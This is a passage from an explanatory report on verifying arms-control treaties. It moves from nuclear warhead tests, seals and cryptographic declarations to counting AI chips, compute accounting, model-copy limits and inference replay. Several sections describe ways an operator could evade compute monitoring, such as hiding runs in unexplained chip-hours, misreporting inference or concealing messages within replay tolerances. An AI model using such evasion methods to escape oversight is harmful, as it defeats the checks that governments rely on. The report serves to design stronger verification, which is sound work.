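The system measures each neutron's energy by timing its flight over about two metres. The circuit counts neutrons only in two agreed time windows. One window covers an energy that uranium-235 absorbs strongly, and the other covers energies that neither main uranium isotope absorbs strongly. The inspector sees the two totals on a row of lights and divides one by the other. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam prevents the inspector from calculating how much uranium-235 is in the object.

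The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a warhead, and 0.482 for a dummy of depleted uranium, a difference of six times the measurement uncertainty. The circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, and the raw detector signal passes through only 15 of them. That is a large improvement on a chip with millions of components, though the parties would still have to authenticate the detector, its power supply and its cables.

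The test was easy in other respects. The samples were flat plates at opposite extremes of enrichment. The team had no plutonium and did not test whether the device could detect a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The neutron generator's output varied by more than 15% on one day, so the main result uses only the two stable days.

### Tags, seals and chain of custody

Even a perfect test shows only what was in the container at the time. Afterwards, inspectors need a chain of custody, meaning an unbroken record that the object is still the one they tested. A tag gives a container an identity that nobody can copy, and a seal shows whether anyone has opened it. One American design, the reflective particle tag, does both. A technician applies reflective particles across a weld or joint. Their random arrangement identifies the container, and opening the joint breaks the pattern.

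Under the plan by Glaser and his co-authors, the chain of custody starts at a deployed missile. Inspectors choose the reference warhead there, watch it being sealed in a container and follow it to the dismantlement plant. If the chain breaks, the host could have swapped in a dummy, and the later radiation tests would compare other dummies with it.

Tags could also make counting easier. Once every declared warhead had one, inspectors could count tags instead of repeating the radiation test, and an untagged warhead anywhere would be evidence of a violation. They could then measure only a random sample of the containers, much as New START's inspectors opened only a few missiles. The Program on Science and Global Security (2020) at Princeton rates direct measurement as giving the highest confidence that a declaration is correct, but says it is highly intrusive and relies on information barriers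 that are extremely difficult to certify and authenticate. Tags and seals require less access, but they can only confirm that an object hasn't been swapped since it was sealed, even if it was a dummy from the start.

### A sealed list of warhead locations

All these methods begin with a declaration, and a state may refuse to make one because an adversary could use a list of warhead locations to choose targets. In 2019, Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* that a state could commit to a complete list at the start and reveal it one entry at a time.

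The method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or find a different text that gives the same string. Suppose a state has four sites with 40, 0, 25 and 60 warheads. It writes an entry for each, adds a long random number and hashes the entry. Without the random number, an opponent could hash guesses such as "site 4, 60 warheads" until one matched. The state then hashes the strings together in pairs:

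- the strings for sites 1 and 2 give string A
- the strings for sites 3 and 4 give string B
- strings A and B give the top string, which the state publishes

A year later, the other side asks to inspect site 4. The state reveals the entry for site 4, the string for site 3 and string A. The inspectors hash the entry, combine the result with the string for site 3 to get B, and combine B with A. If they reach the published top string, the entry is unchanged from the original list. They learn nothing about the other three sites. If they then find 65 warheads at site 4, the state cannot claim that it had declared 65.

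Philippe and colleagues worked through this approach for North Korea. They laid a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, over the country and gave every point its own entry, even if nothing was there. They expected only 100 to 200 entries to describe real sites. North Korean diplomats could hand over the entire commitment as a 256-bit string on a piece of paper.

The empty entries help to check that the declaration is complete. If the United States suspected a hidden site, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to show whether it had declared anything there. Inspectors would visit a declared site in its turn, but an undeclared one would need a special inspection straight away. The parties would presumably have to limit such questions, because by asking thousands of them the United States could map the sites that the escrow was meant to hide.

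The escrow stops a state from changing its list later, but not from leaving warheads off it. Its secrecy also has to outlast the treaty. Researchers have broken older hash functions by finding two documents that produce the same string, which would let a state prepare two versions of an entry and choose between them. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, so that the commitment holds as long as one of them is unbroken.

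### Proposals since New START's decline

Recent proposals extend these tools to individual warheads and to states without a treaty partner. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "warhead passport" that would use cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to track each warhead. Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines a zero-knowledge protocol with machine learning, so researchers outside the West are also interested in the problem.

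UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests that a state could act alone. It would commit cryptographically to a declaration of its silos, let a public random number generator choose some of them, and show, in view of satellites, that any chosen silos it had declared empty held no missile. This could support a limit on deployed missiles but would reveal nothing about warheads in storage.

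No treaty has yet used any of these methods to count warheads. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has tried, under an arms control agreement, to prove to another that it has dismantled a warhead. Russia and the United States briefly discussed a freeze on all their warheads in 2020, but Russia called the "intrusive verification measures" that the United States proposed unacceptable.

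## Compute in data centres: counting chips and accounting for their use

The walls of a data centre hide both the AI chips inside and the work they do. A missile's load stays the same until a crew opens the silo, but a data centre's operator can change what the chips do without moving them. Inspectors who had counted all the chips would therefore still need evidence of how the operator was using them.

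*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the number of operations in a training run. The deal would depend on members both tracking AI chips to learn where the computing capacity was and checking how the owners used them.

### Four possible units

Negotiators could limit accelerators, their peak speed, the electricity they draw or the operations they perform:

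| Unit | What an outsider can learn | How the limit ages |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Little without a register or an inspection | A newer chip does more work but still counts as one |
| Peak operations per second | Follows from the number and type of chips | Gives faster chips a higher count, but growing sites soon press against a fixed cap |
| Electrical power | A rough figure from satellite images | More efficient chips do more work with the same power |
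| Operations performed | Almost nothing | Better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result |

Analysts can add up different kinds of chip by comparing their peak speeds. *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, converts all chips into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia accelerator that can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the format that most large training runs use. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 76% of that speed, so 100 of them count as about 76 H100s.

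The conversion works much like attribution under START I, because every chip of a type gets the same number whatever it is doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this unit but warns that memory and software, which the conversion leaves out, also affect how useful a chip is.

A power limit would be the easiest to check from outside, but it would favour the side with the better chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report, cites an estimate that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as their Chinese rivals. At equal power, a Chinese site would have about 40% of an American site's computing capacity. China would therefore probably prefer a limit on peak speed, even though satellites cannot measure peak speed directly.

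Any fixed cap would quickly come under pressure. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that trend continued at uncapped sites, a site capped at today's record would have less than a third of the largest site's capacity after one year and less than a tenth after two. By comparison, START I gave its parties seven years to reach their limits.

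The number of operations performed is the closest measure of what a limit on training is meant to control. The EU already uses this measure in its AI Act, which places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the training compute of leading systems has doubled about every six months, and that other researchers have recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶. Developers report their own totals, and the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking them.

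### Estimating capacity from outside

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof. Epoch's analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat these can remove, and from that work out how much power the computers can draw. They divide this figure by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to estimate the number of chips. They guess which chips are inside from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

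The cooling step can be very accurate. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow given in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure. But when they mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts.

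Where Epoch had other evidence for comparison, its cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. That range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had tuned the model on the same data. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Even an exact power figure leaves the number of chips uncertain. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and needs 1.2 megawatts in total for every megawatt that reaches its computers, with the rest going to cooling and other overhead:

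100 MW ÷ 1.2 = 83.3 MW for computers

83.3 MW ÷ 1.2 kW = about 69,000 accelerators

83.3 MW ÷ 2 kW = about 42,000 accelerators

An analyst who did not know whether each accelerator needed 1.2 or 2 kilowatts could not choose between these totals. If the power estimate could also be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the range would widen to between 30,000 and 97,000 accelerators.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what analysts can learn about a site in a less open country. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows it from the clearing of the land in October 2023. In a June 2025 image, fans on Building 1's cooling towers had left coloured streaks, a sign that they were spinning, so the analysts concluded that the building was running. In March 2026, water vapour rose above Building 1 but not Building 4, where a crane still stood. By May, Building 4 had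 spinning fans and cars parked in front, and by August Building 5 was running. Epoch's November 2026 update puts the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The total is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, according to Xataka. Epoch checked its work against other equipment at the site. The four buildings with dense cooling, one of them not yet running, could support 286 megawatts, while the substation could supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230. These figures agree fairly well, but they are all estimates of power capacity rather than counts of chips.

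The chip count rests on weaker evidence. Epoch assumed that Huawei had filled about 76% of the racks, the reported rate for the surrounding district. If Huawei had filled every rack, the site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents but look the same from above. The ratio of power to computing speed can also change within one site. Epoch expects a new building to add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, or 3.6 kilowatts each, compared with 2.1 in the buildings now running.

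Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. None of these errors is large enough to reverse that ranking, but they would matter much more under a treaty. If each site were limited to 100,000 H100-equivalents, then with an error of up to a factor of 1.4 either way, Horinger could have anywhere from 58,000 to 113,000, and nobody could tell from satellite images whether it complied.

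Satellite images are more useful for checking what a company says about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Images taken before the roof hides the interior can also show where the racks will go.

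At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines by April 2025. The Federation of American Scientists says the permits allowed 15. By October, a satellite image showed 12. But estimates of the site's power based on its cooling equipment ranged widely, from 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. The study's author had also worked on Epoch's satellite project, so the study's support for Epoch's method is not fully independent.

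Much less is visible once a site is finished. Cars in the car park show that staff are present, but not what the computers are doing. Some standard Amazon buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists suggests adding thermal images, which a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take at a resolution of 3.5 metres. These might show whether a building was running hot, but a training run or a busy day of customer requests could heat it.

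### Counting chips at declared sites

Inspectors could use a register of chips instead of guesswork. It would list each accelerator's unique identifier, such as a serial number, along with its owner and location. Owners would report every sale and move, much as New START's parties reported changes to their missiles.

Parts of such a system already exist because chipmakers and cloud companies keep sales records for business reasons. Governments would have to require the rest. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, proposed that exporters of controlled AI chips notify the US government of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending chip controls, says American rules from January 2026 already require chipmakers to identify their customers and vouch for the security of the buildings where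 the chips will go.

Inspectors could start checking a register with simple methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Sampling is easier here than it was for missiles, because inspectors can check hundreds of chips in one visit once they are inside. If 1% of the chips on a register of 100,000 were missing, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

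This works only if an operator cannot hide missing chips with dummies or copied serial numbers. Inspectors who read serial numbers from a screen would be trusting the operator's software, so they would sometimes have to remove a chip and examine it. They would also need tags that are hard to copy, like those proposed for warhead containers. A perfect match would confirm the entries in the register but would not show that it listed every chip.

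Location attestation could reduce the number of visits. Several servers at known locations each send the chip a message and time how long it takes to return a reply signed with a secret key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server. An operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it arrive sooner. Each server's timing places the chip within a circle, and using several servers narrows its location to the area where the circles overlap.

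The weak point is that someone could extract the key and put it in another device at an approved site, which would answer while the real chip worked elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think most versions would need better protection against tampering than chips now have. CNAS proposed a software version for exported chips, to show that they were not in China. That might expose ordinary smugglers, but a government with its own chip laboratories would be much better able to defeat it. A chip's location also doesn't show what it is computing.

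### Accounting for the chips' time

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verification of large-scale AI work into four subgoals. Inspectors would need to establish that:

- the operator produced its declared models and outputs in the way it described
- those models, and their data and code, have the properties the agreement requires
- declared work accounts for all the use of known data centres
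- nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rules

The first pair concerns whether a declaration is correct, and the second whether it is complete. Compute accounting addresses the third subgoal. An operator declares every job, and inspectors compare the total with what the chips could have done. Inspectors need to show only that the time left over is too short for a violation, without having to explain every minute of it.

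Take a data centre with 50,000 H100s over a month of 30 days:

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available, 50,000 chips × 720 hours | 36 million |
| Declared training | 20 million |
| Declared inference | 11 million |
| Repairs and idle time confirmed by inspectors | 2 million |
| Unexplained | 3 million |

Chips rarely reach their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data. If they averaged 40% of the peak, the unexplained time would be enough for

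3 million × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations

This is just below a limit of 10²⁵ operations. At 50% of the peak, the same 3 million chip-hours would allow 1.08 × 10²⁵, just above it. An operator with more efficient software than the inspectors knew about could therefore complete a forbidden run in what looked like too few chip-hours. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best efficiency a site could achieve, and the power it would draw, among the unsolved research problems.

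Unexplained hours can also add up across months and sites. An operator could save a run's progress at the end of each month and continue in the next, or spread the run over several sites. Inspectors would have to carry the unexplained hours forward and combine the accounts of every site that could work together. They would also have to keep the allowance for unexplained hours small, because Horinger, at 40% of its peak speed, could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 43 hours, or 6% of a month.

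The declared entries could be false too. An operator might report 11 million chip-hours of inference when the work took only 8 million, and use the other 3 million for secret training. To catch this, inspectors would have to measure how long a sample of the declared work takes, which is one purpose of replay.

Ansari rates 20 hardware tools for this and related tasks by how close they are to use. His ratings for the monitoring tools suggest that inspectors could have crude evidence now but would wait years for precise evidence:

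| Tool | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours and equipment for each customer | Already in use, but does not cover a company's own chips |
| Power meters | How hard a whole site is working | Already in use, but cannot tell training from other heavy computing |
| Workload classifiers | Whether a job looks like AI training | 95% accurate with cooperative users, not tested against deliberate evasion |
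| Secure counters on chips | Operations performed by each chip | No working prototype |

H100s already contain counters for operations, but these are meant for finding faults, and the operator can access them through the chip's internal software. One proposed replacement would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, using less than 1% of its area. Another would put the chip and a separate monitoring processor in a sealed enclosure. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them.

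He concludes that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. That is a fair reading of his table, but it gives little weight to tools that do not involve new chips. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, only one of which depends on features inside the accelerator. Two others would use separate devices to record traffic between chips or measure physical signs such as power. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

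Inspectors could begin with the human layers soon, since large projects need many workers. But a whistleblower programme works only if someone speaks up, and a state could choose loyal staff for a secret run or threaten those who talked. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reaches a similar judgment: states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They would install simple monitoring devices in existing data centres and build another data centre, checked by both sides, where computers could analyse the records without revealing them. The forecast assumes serious investment, and without it the tools may not be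 ready in five years.

### Looking for undeclared chips

The fourth subgoal is the hardest to meet by watching buildings. Epoch estimates that its database, which relies heavily on satellite images, covered 46% of the world's AI compute in December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. Most of the owners it tracks were not trying to hide their compute. A state that wanted to hide its chips could spread them among ordinary warehouses, and the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even a large site in satellite images without a clue to its location.

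Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory. Few factories make advanced AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors could take the number of chips produced and subtract those that are registered or known to have been scrapped. If TSMC had made a million chips and 985,000 were accounted for in this way, inspectors would need to look for the other 15,000. No comparable outside record exists for Soviet or American warheads, which each country built in its own plants.

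The method is weaker for chips that China makes itself, since inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. This gap is fairly small for now. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The gap will grow if China builds more advanced factories, which is why Ansari thinks the opportunity to build controls into the supply chain is temporary.

Chips that have already left the factory are the larger difficulty. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would fill eight sites the size of Horinger. A mismatch in trade figures is one sign of how this happened. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

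The chips smuggled past American export controls would be the easiest to use in a secret project, because no seller's record connects them to their present owners. The Chinese government would not necessarily hide them from a treaty, and it might not know where they all are either. An agreement would need an opening inventory, and the range of smuggling estimates shows how far off that inventory could be.

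Two writers for ChinaTalk tried to estimate China's total by different routes. The first added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, the other writer started from the work that Chinese AI services must be doing. This required an installed base of about 558,000, and he assumed that only 20% of all China's chips were working at any moment:

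558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million

The writers had not compared numbers beforehand, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The second writer thought the working share could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, which would give a total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. That range is too wide to help a treaty inspector looking for a few hundred thousand missing chips.

Intelligence agencies might do better, since they can intercept messages, recruit staff and track unusual purchases of electrical transformers or cooling equipment. Even so, they would face much the same difficulty as American agencies did with stored Soviet missiles. Unlike a missile in a warehouse, a secret data centre needs electricity whenever it is running, but it can be useful long before anyone finds it.

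### Plan A's missing 1.5%

The most detailed proposal for tracking the world's chips is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China regulate AI together and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040.

Under a plan described in Astral Codex Ten, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with their governments and submit to inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of each training run, and would have to be able to prove what code they were running. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely.

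Plan A would track 98.5% of chips at audited sites, leaving 1.5% outside the system, according to the short summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). At the optimistic end of the project's range, only about 0.1% of compute would be untracked.

A small share of the world's chips can still be a large number. Epoch's figures for China imply that the world had very roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1.5% of that is 300,000, almost four times Horinger's total. Working together at 40% of peak speed, these chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five days. The plan therefore could not guarantee that nobody crossed a fixed threshold of that size, but it could keep a secret project far behind the monitored ones.

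How far behind depends heavily on the exact share. The scenario includes a pause in the mid-2030s, when models reach the level of a human genius and researchers work on making them safe. During a pause, 1.5% of the world's chips would need 67 months to do what all of them could do in one month, and 0.1% would need more than 80 years.

Plan A assumes that engineers can develop the verification technology in one to two years, and that untrackable computing will become practical in about ten. Both assumptions look optimistic beside the other estimates. Harack and colleagues allow five years of serious effort, and Ansari's figures for secure chips total five and a half to eight years if deployment begins only after development ends. However, the plan allows cruder off-switches in the meantime, so it does not need every feature at the start.

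The definition of an AI chip also matters. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that a secret project would need 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and personal computers to train one leading model. Nobody could gather that many unnoticed. If production of consumer devices were on course to reach about twice today's level, the plan would limit it or require redesigned chips. More efficient algorithms could make consumer devices a problem sooner, and Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that such progress may be rapid. They also assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. On those assumptions, even the untracked 1.5%, scattered over hundreds of buildings, would be a concern.

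### Whether compute is harder to verify than warheads

In 2023 Mauricio Baker, later the lead author of the four-subgoal report, studied nuclear arms control for lessons about AI. He argued that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. That preparation would include developing ways to check hardware without exposing secrets and setting up an early, incomplete inspection system that states could extend quickly.

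The claim holds up well for counting chips. Accelerators are commercial products, so an inspector learns much less from looking at one than from looking at an uncovered reentry vehicle. Few factories make them, the buildings that house them are large, and they need a constant supply of power. Inspectors could sample hundreds of chips in the time New START's teams needed to see one missile's front section.

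The argument is much less convincing for how the chips are used. New START inspectors only had to count objects on a missile, and changing a missile's load took hours of heavy work. A data-centre inspector would have to reconstruct a month of activity that left no physical trace except heat and records that the operator controls. The nearest nuclear comparison is confirming warheads in storage without seeing their design, which no treaty has done. The argument therefore depends mostly on Baker's condition about preparation. Two years later, he and his colleagues still listed the necessary tools as research problems.

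Daley argued in August 2026 that better monitoring also leaks more information. Power meters reveal little beyond how busy a site is. Billing records show who is using it and for how long, and a device that records traffic between chips may capture the model itself. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, and it is especially difficult where a military or intelligence agency shares the building with commercial customers.

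Several designs are meant to provide evidence without revealing secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes attaching simple recording devices to the network cables of existing data centres. The operator would keep the recorded data and give the inspectors only hashes, the same kind of commitment that Philippe and colleagues proposed for lists of warhead sites. Inspectors would later pick some records at random. Computers in an isolated room would check these against the hashes and release only an answer in an agreed form.

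If this worked, inspectors could examine more of the records without more information leaking. But the inspectors must trust that the answer from the isolated room is true, and the operator must trust that nothing else gets out. The draft proposes that each side supply its own simple processors and compare the results, while guards and cameras watch the equipment. This is meant to avoid relying on any chip that both sides would have to trust. It has the same weakness as the information barriers for warheads, because each side would be looking for flaws in equipment that its rival had helped to build.

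A mismatched hash would also be hard to interpret. The cause could be cheating by the operator, a stray particle that changed one bit in memory, or an error in the checking software. The draft proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on steps for investigating a mismatch, with more disclosure at each step. An operator that had not cheated could then have to reveal some of its secrets to prove that the mismatch was accidental.

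## Deployed model instances: limiting and checking how many copies run

An AI agreement might limit how many copies of a model run at once, since a million copies can do far more work, or harm, than ten. Negotiators would first have to decide what to count, because "model instance" can mean at least three things:

- a copy of the model's weights (the internal numbers that training sets), loaded into the memory of one or more accelerators
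- a conversation that a loaded copy is serving
- an agent, meaning a model that works through a task with software tools, perhaps for hours

In this section, "copy" means a loaded set of weights. Counting copies, conversations or agents gives very different totals because one copy can serve many conversations at once. At each step, the accelerators read the weights and produce the next token, a word or part of a word, for a whole batch of conversations. If one company serves 50 conversations from one copy and another uses 50 copies for one conversation each, both have the same number of conversations, but the second has 50 times as many copies. Agents are even harder to count. One that is waiting for a program to finish may use no accelerator, while another may start ten helpers.

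None of the three has anything like the identifier on a New START missile. A hash of the weights identifies the model, but every copy of that model gives the same hash. The number of copies can also change quickly, so a count at noon would reveal little about the number running at one o'clock. An operator that can read a one-terabyte file at 10 gigabytes a second needs 100 seconds to load a new copy, and it can remove the copy by overwriting the memory.

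### A ceiling set by memory

Negotiators could count how many copies the hardware could hold instead of how many are running. SALT II did this for bombers with long-range cruise missiles, counting each bomber as if it carried the most missiles its type could carry.

Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, and a model's weights fill one terabyte. These figures are illustrative.

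100,000 × 192 GB = 19.2 million GB

19.2 million GB ÷ 1,000 GB = 19,200 copies

The site could not use that many, because each conversation also needs memory for what the model has computed about the text so far. If half the memory goes to this, 9,600 copies fit. At 50 conversations per copy, the site could run at most 480,000 conversations, or 4.8 per accelerator. A worldwide limit of 10 million conversations would then mean a limit of about 2.1 million accelerators of this type, and inspectors would only have to count chips.

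The ceiling depends heavily on the size of the model. Engineers can compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, usually at some cost in quality, or they can use a smaller model:

| Model | Weights | Copies, with half the memory kept free | Conversations at 50 per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 GB | 9,600 | 480,000 |
| Compressed to half the size | 500 GB | 19,200 | 960,000 |
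| Compressed to a quarter | 250 GB | 38,400 | 1,920,000 |
| Smaller model | 100 GB | 96,000 | 4,800,000 |

The last column assumes that compressing the model also halves the working memory each conversation needs, from 20 gigabytes in the first row to 10 in the second. If every conversation still needed 20, the operator could keep 9,600 copies, compress each to half its size and use the freed memory for more conversations, for a total of 720,000 instead of 960,000.

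Lighter reentry vehicles posed a similar problem under START I, which banned flight tests of them that would have raised the number of warheads a missile was counted as carrying. A treaty could likewise fix the smallest permitted version of each model. But engineers can compress a model without anything like a flight test for inspectors to observe, so a cautious negotiator would calculate the ceiling from the smallest model that mattered. The official number would then be very high, and far above the real one at many sites, because a data centre that spent the whole month on training would still count as serving hundreds of thousands of conversations.

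A memory ceiling limits how many copies can run but doesn't show what the chips are doing. To check that, a verifier might want evidence that only permitted models run, that only inference runs, or that no more than N copies run. Researchers have worked mainly on the first two.

### Checking that only permitted models run

The first step is to list the permitted models. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that developers commit to every saved version of a model by giving its hash to an independent body, and deploy only approved versions, even inside the company. The list takes little effort to make and reveals almost nothing except how many versions exist. Baker and colleagues suggest that secured chips could run safety tests on the declared model, which would connect its hash to an approval. But the list doesn't show which models are running.

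Recorded network traffic could supply some of that evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that would hash and timestamp everything entering or leaving a data centre. If the operator could later show that its declared work accounted for all of this traffic, inspectors could conclude that no undeclared work had communicated with the outside.

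The system overview proposes placing such devices around groups of a few hundred accelerators. A group that size can hold a whole model, so the heaviest traffic would stay inside the group and the device would record mainly requests and answers. The device would hash packets in bulk without interpreting them, so the operator would also write a manifest saying, for example, which run of hashes was the answer to which request.

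The recording device could leak secrets, perhaps through the timing or colour of its light pulses. The operator would therefore convert its signal from light to electricity and back, which removes such patterns. A glass splitter would send the inspectors' equipment a copy of what the operator forwarded. The overview's target is a total cost below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, but the design exists only on paper. The overview also does not establish how much ordinary traffic, such as file transfers and maintenance, an operator could account for in practice.

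The recorded hashes would show that an answer had not changed since it left, but not which model had produced it. To check the model, inspectors would use replay, which means rerunning a random sample of the recorded requests on the declared model and comparing the results.

Replay is difficult because the same request can give slightly different numbers each time. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. On an accelerator, the order depends partly on how many conversations are in the batch. If inspectors had to accept small differences, an operator could hide messages or altered software within them.

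Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this variation is predictable. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the accelerator type, the software, the number format, the batch size and the way the model was split across chips stayed the same. The operator would have to record one extra number at each step, the batch size, because the other settings seldom change. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

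Inspectors would not need the same accelerators. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. It reproduced all 71 million intermediate values checked for one main component of a small model. The program does not yet cover training, which more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that four of 20 repeated runs with a fixed model and input produced different tokens. It leaves the cause for future work. An operator could probably remove such differences by changing its software, but inspectors could not assume that every existing system could already replay a run exactly.

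Replaying only a random sample of records keeps the amount of computation low. If an operator misreports 0.1% of its records, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record, by the same formula as for missile inspections. Cankaya's estimates imply that about 30 server processors could recompute 3,200 typical requests in a day, even with a tenfold allowance for the extra work of imitating the accelerators. If the operator misreports only one record in a million, the chance of catching it falls to 0.3%. Such a low chance matters little if the aim is to prevent large-scale use of a banned model, but the check would probably miss a single forbidden request, such as one for help with a weapon.

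Some developers use software that gives the same result whatever the batch size, which makes replay simpler. Estimates of the slowdown vary. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives an overhead of 61.5% for an early version from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, and about 34% after another team improved it. Cankaya puts the loss of throughput at about 20%. These estimates may differ partly because they use different measures, since a job that takes 61.5% longer loses only 38% of its throughput. The slowdown also seems to be shrinking. *Detent* (November 2026) describes a version for models spread over several accelerators that runs at nearly normal speed.

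Replay's larger drawback is that it must expose the exact weights and the users' requests to whoever runs it. The system overview therefore puts the replay machines in its isolated room. There, a small trusted processor would give each machine the inputs but withhold the operator's claimed answer, so a tampered machine could not repeat it.

Isolation protects large secrets better than small ones. If one kilobit a second leaked, a thief would need about 250 years to copy a one-terabyte model, but only 16 seconds to copy a page describing a new training method.

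### Proofs in place of replay

Operators could avoid replay on a rival's machines if their own hardware could produce reliable evidence of what it ran. Some processors have a protected area that can sign a statement about the software inside it. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this kind of evidence, that a specific model produced a specific output, as "near-term" and estimates that companies could comply with a rule requiring it within two or three years. It may be good enough for a government regulating its own companies, but it is much weaker between rivals, because the verifier has to trust the chipmaker and the chipmaker's government.

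Zero-knowledge proofs, which inspired the neutron test for warheads, would remove this need for trust. The operator would prove mathematically that a model with a given hash produced a given answer, and the inspectors would check the proof without seeing the weights.

The obstacle is the computing required. *Seal, Then Sample* measured a related method that proves a random sample of the model's layers. For one inference with Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, this took about 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent recalculating the answer in whole numbers and recording the steps. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and did not require the weights.

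Proving every answer would take too much computing, but inspectors might need proofs for only a few. Suppose a proof takes a million times as much computing as the original token, and the operator sets aside 0.1% of its capacity for proofs. It could then prove one token in a billion. A service that produced 2 trillion tokens a day could prove 2,000 of them. If 0.1% of the tokens were false, those proofs would have an 86% chance of catching at least one. But if each proof also had to cover the 10,000 tokens before it, the service could complete only one proof every five days. A mistake in the mathematical description of the model could also let a false statement pass.

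### Checking that only inference runs

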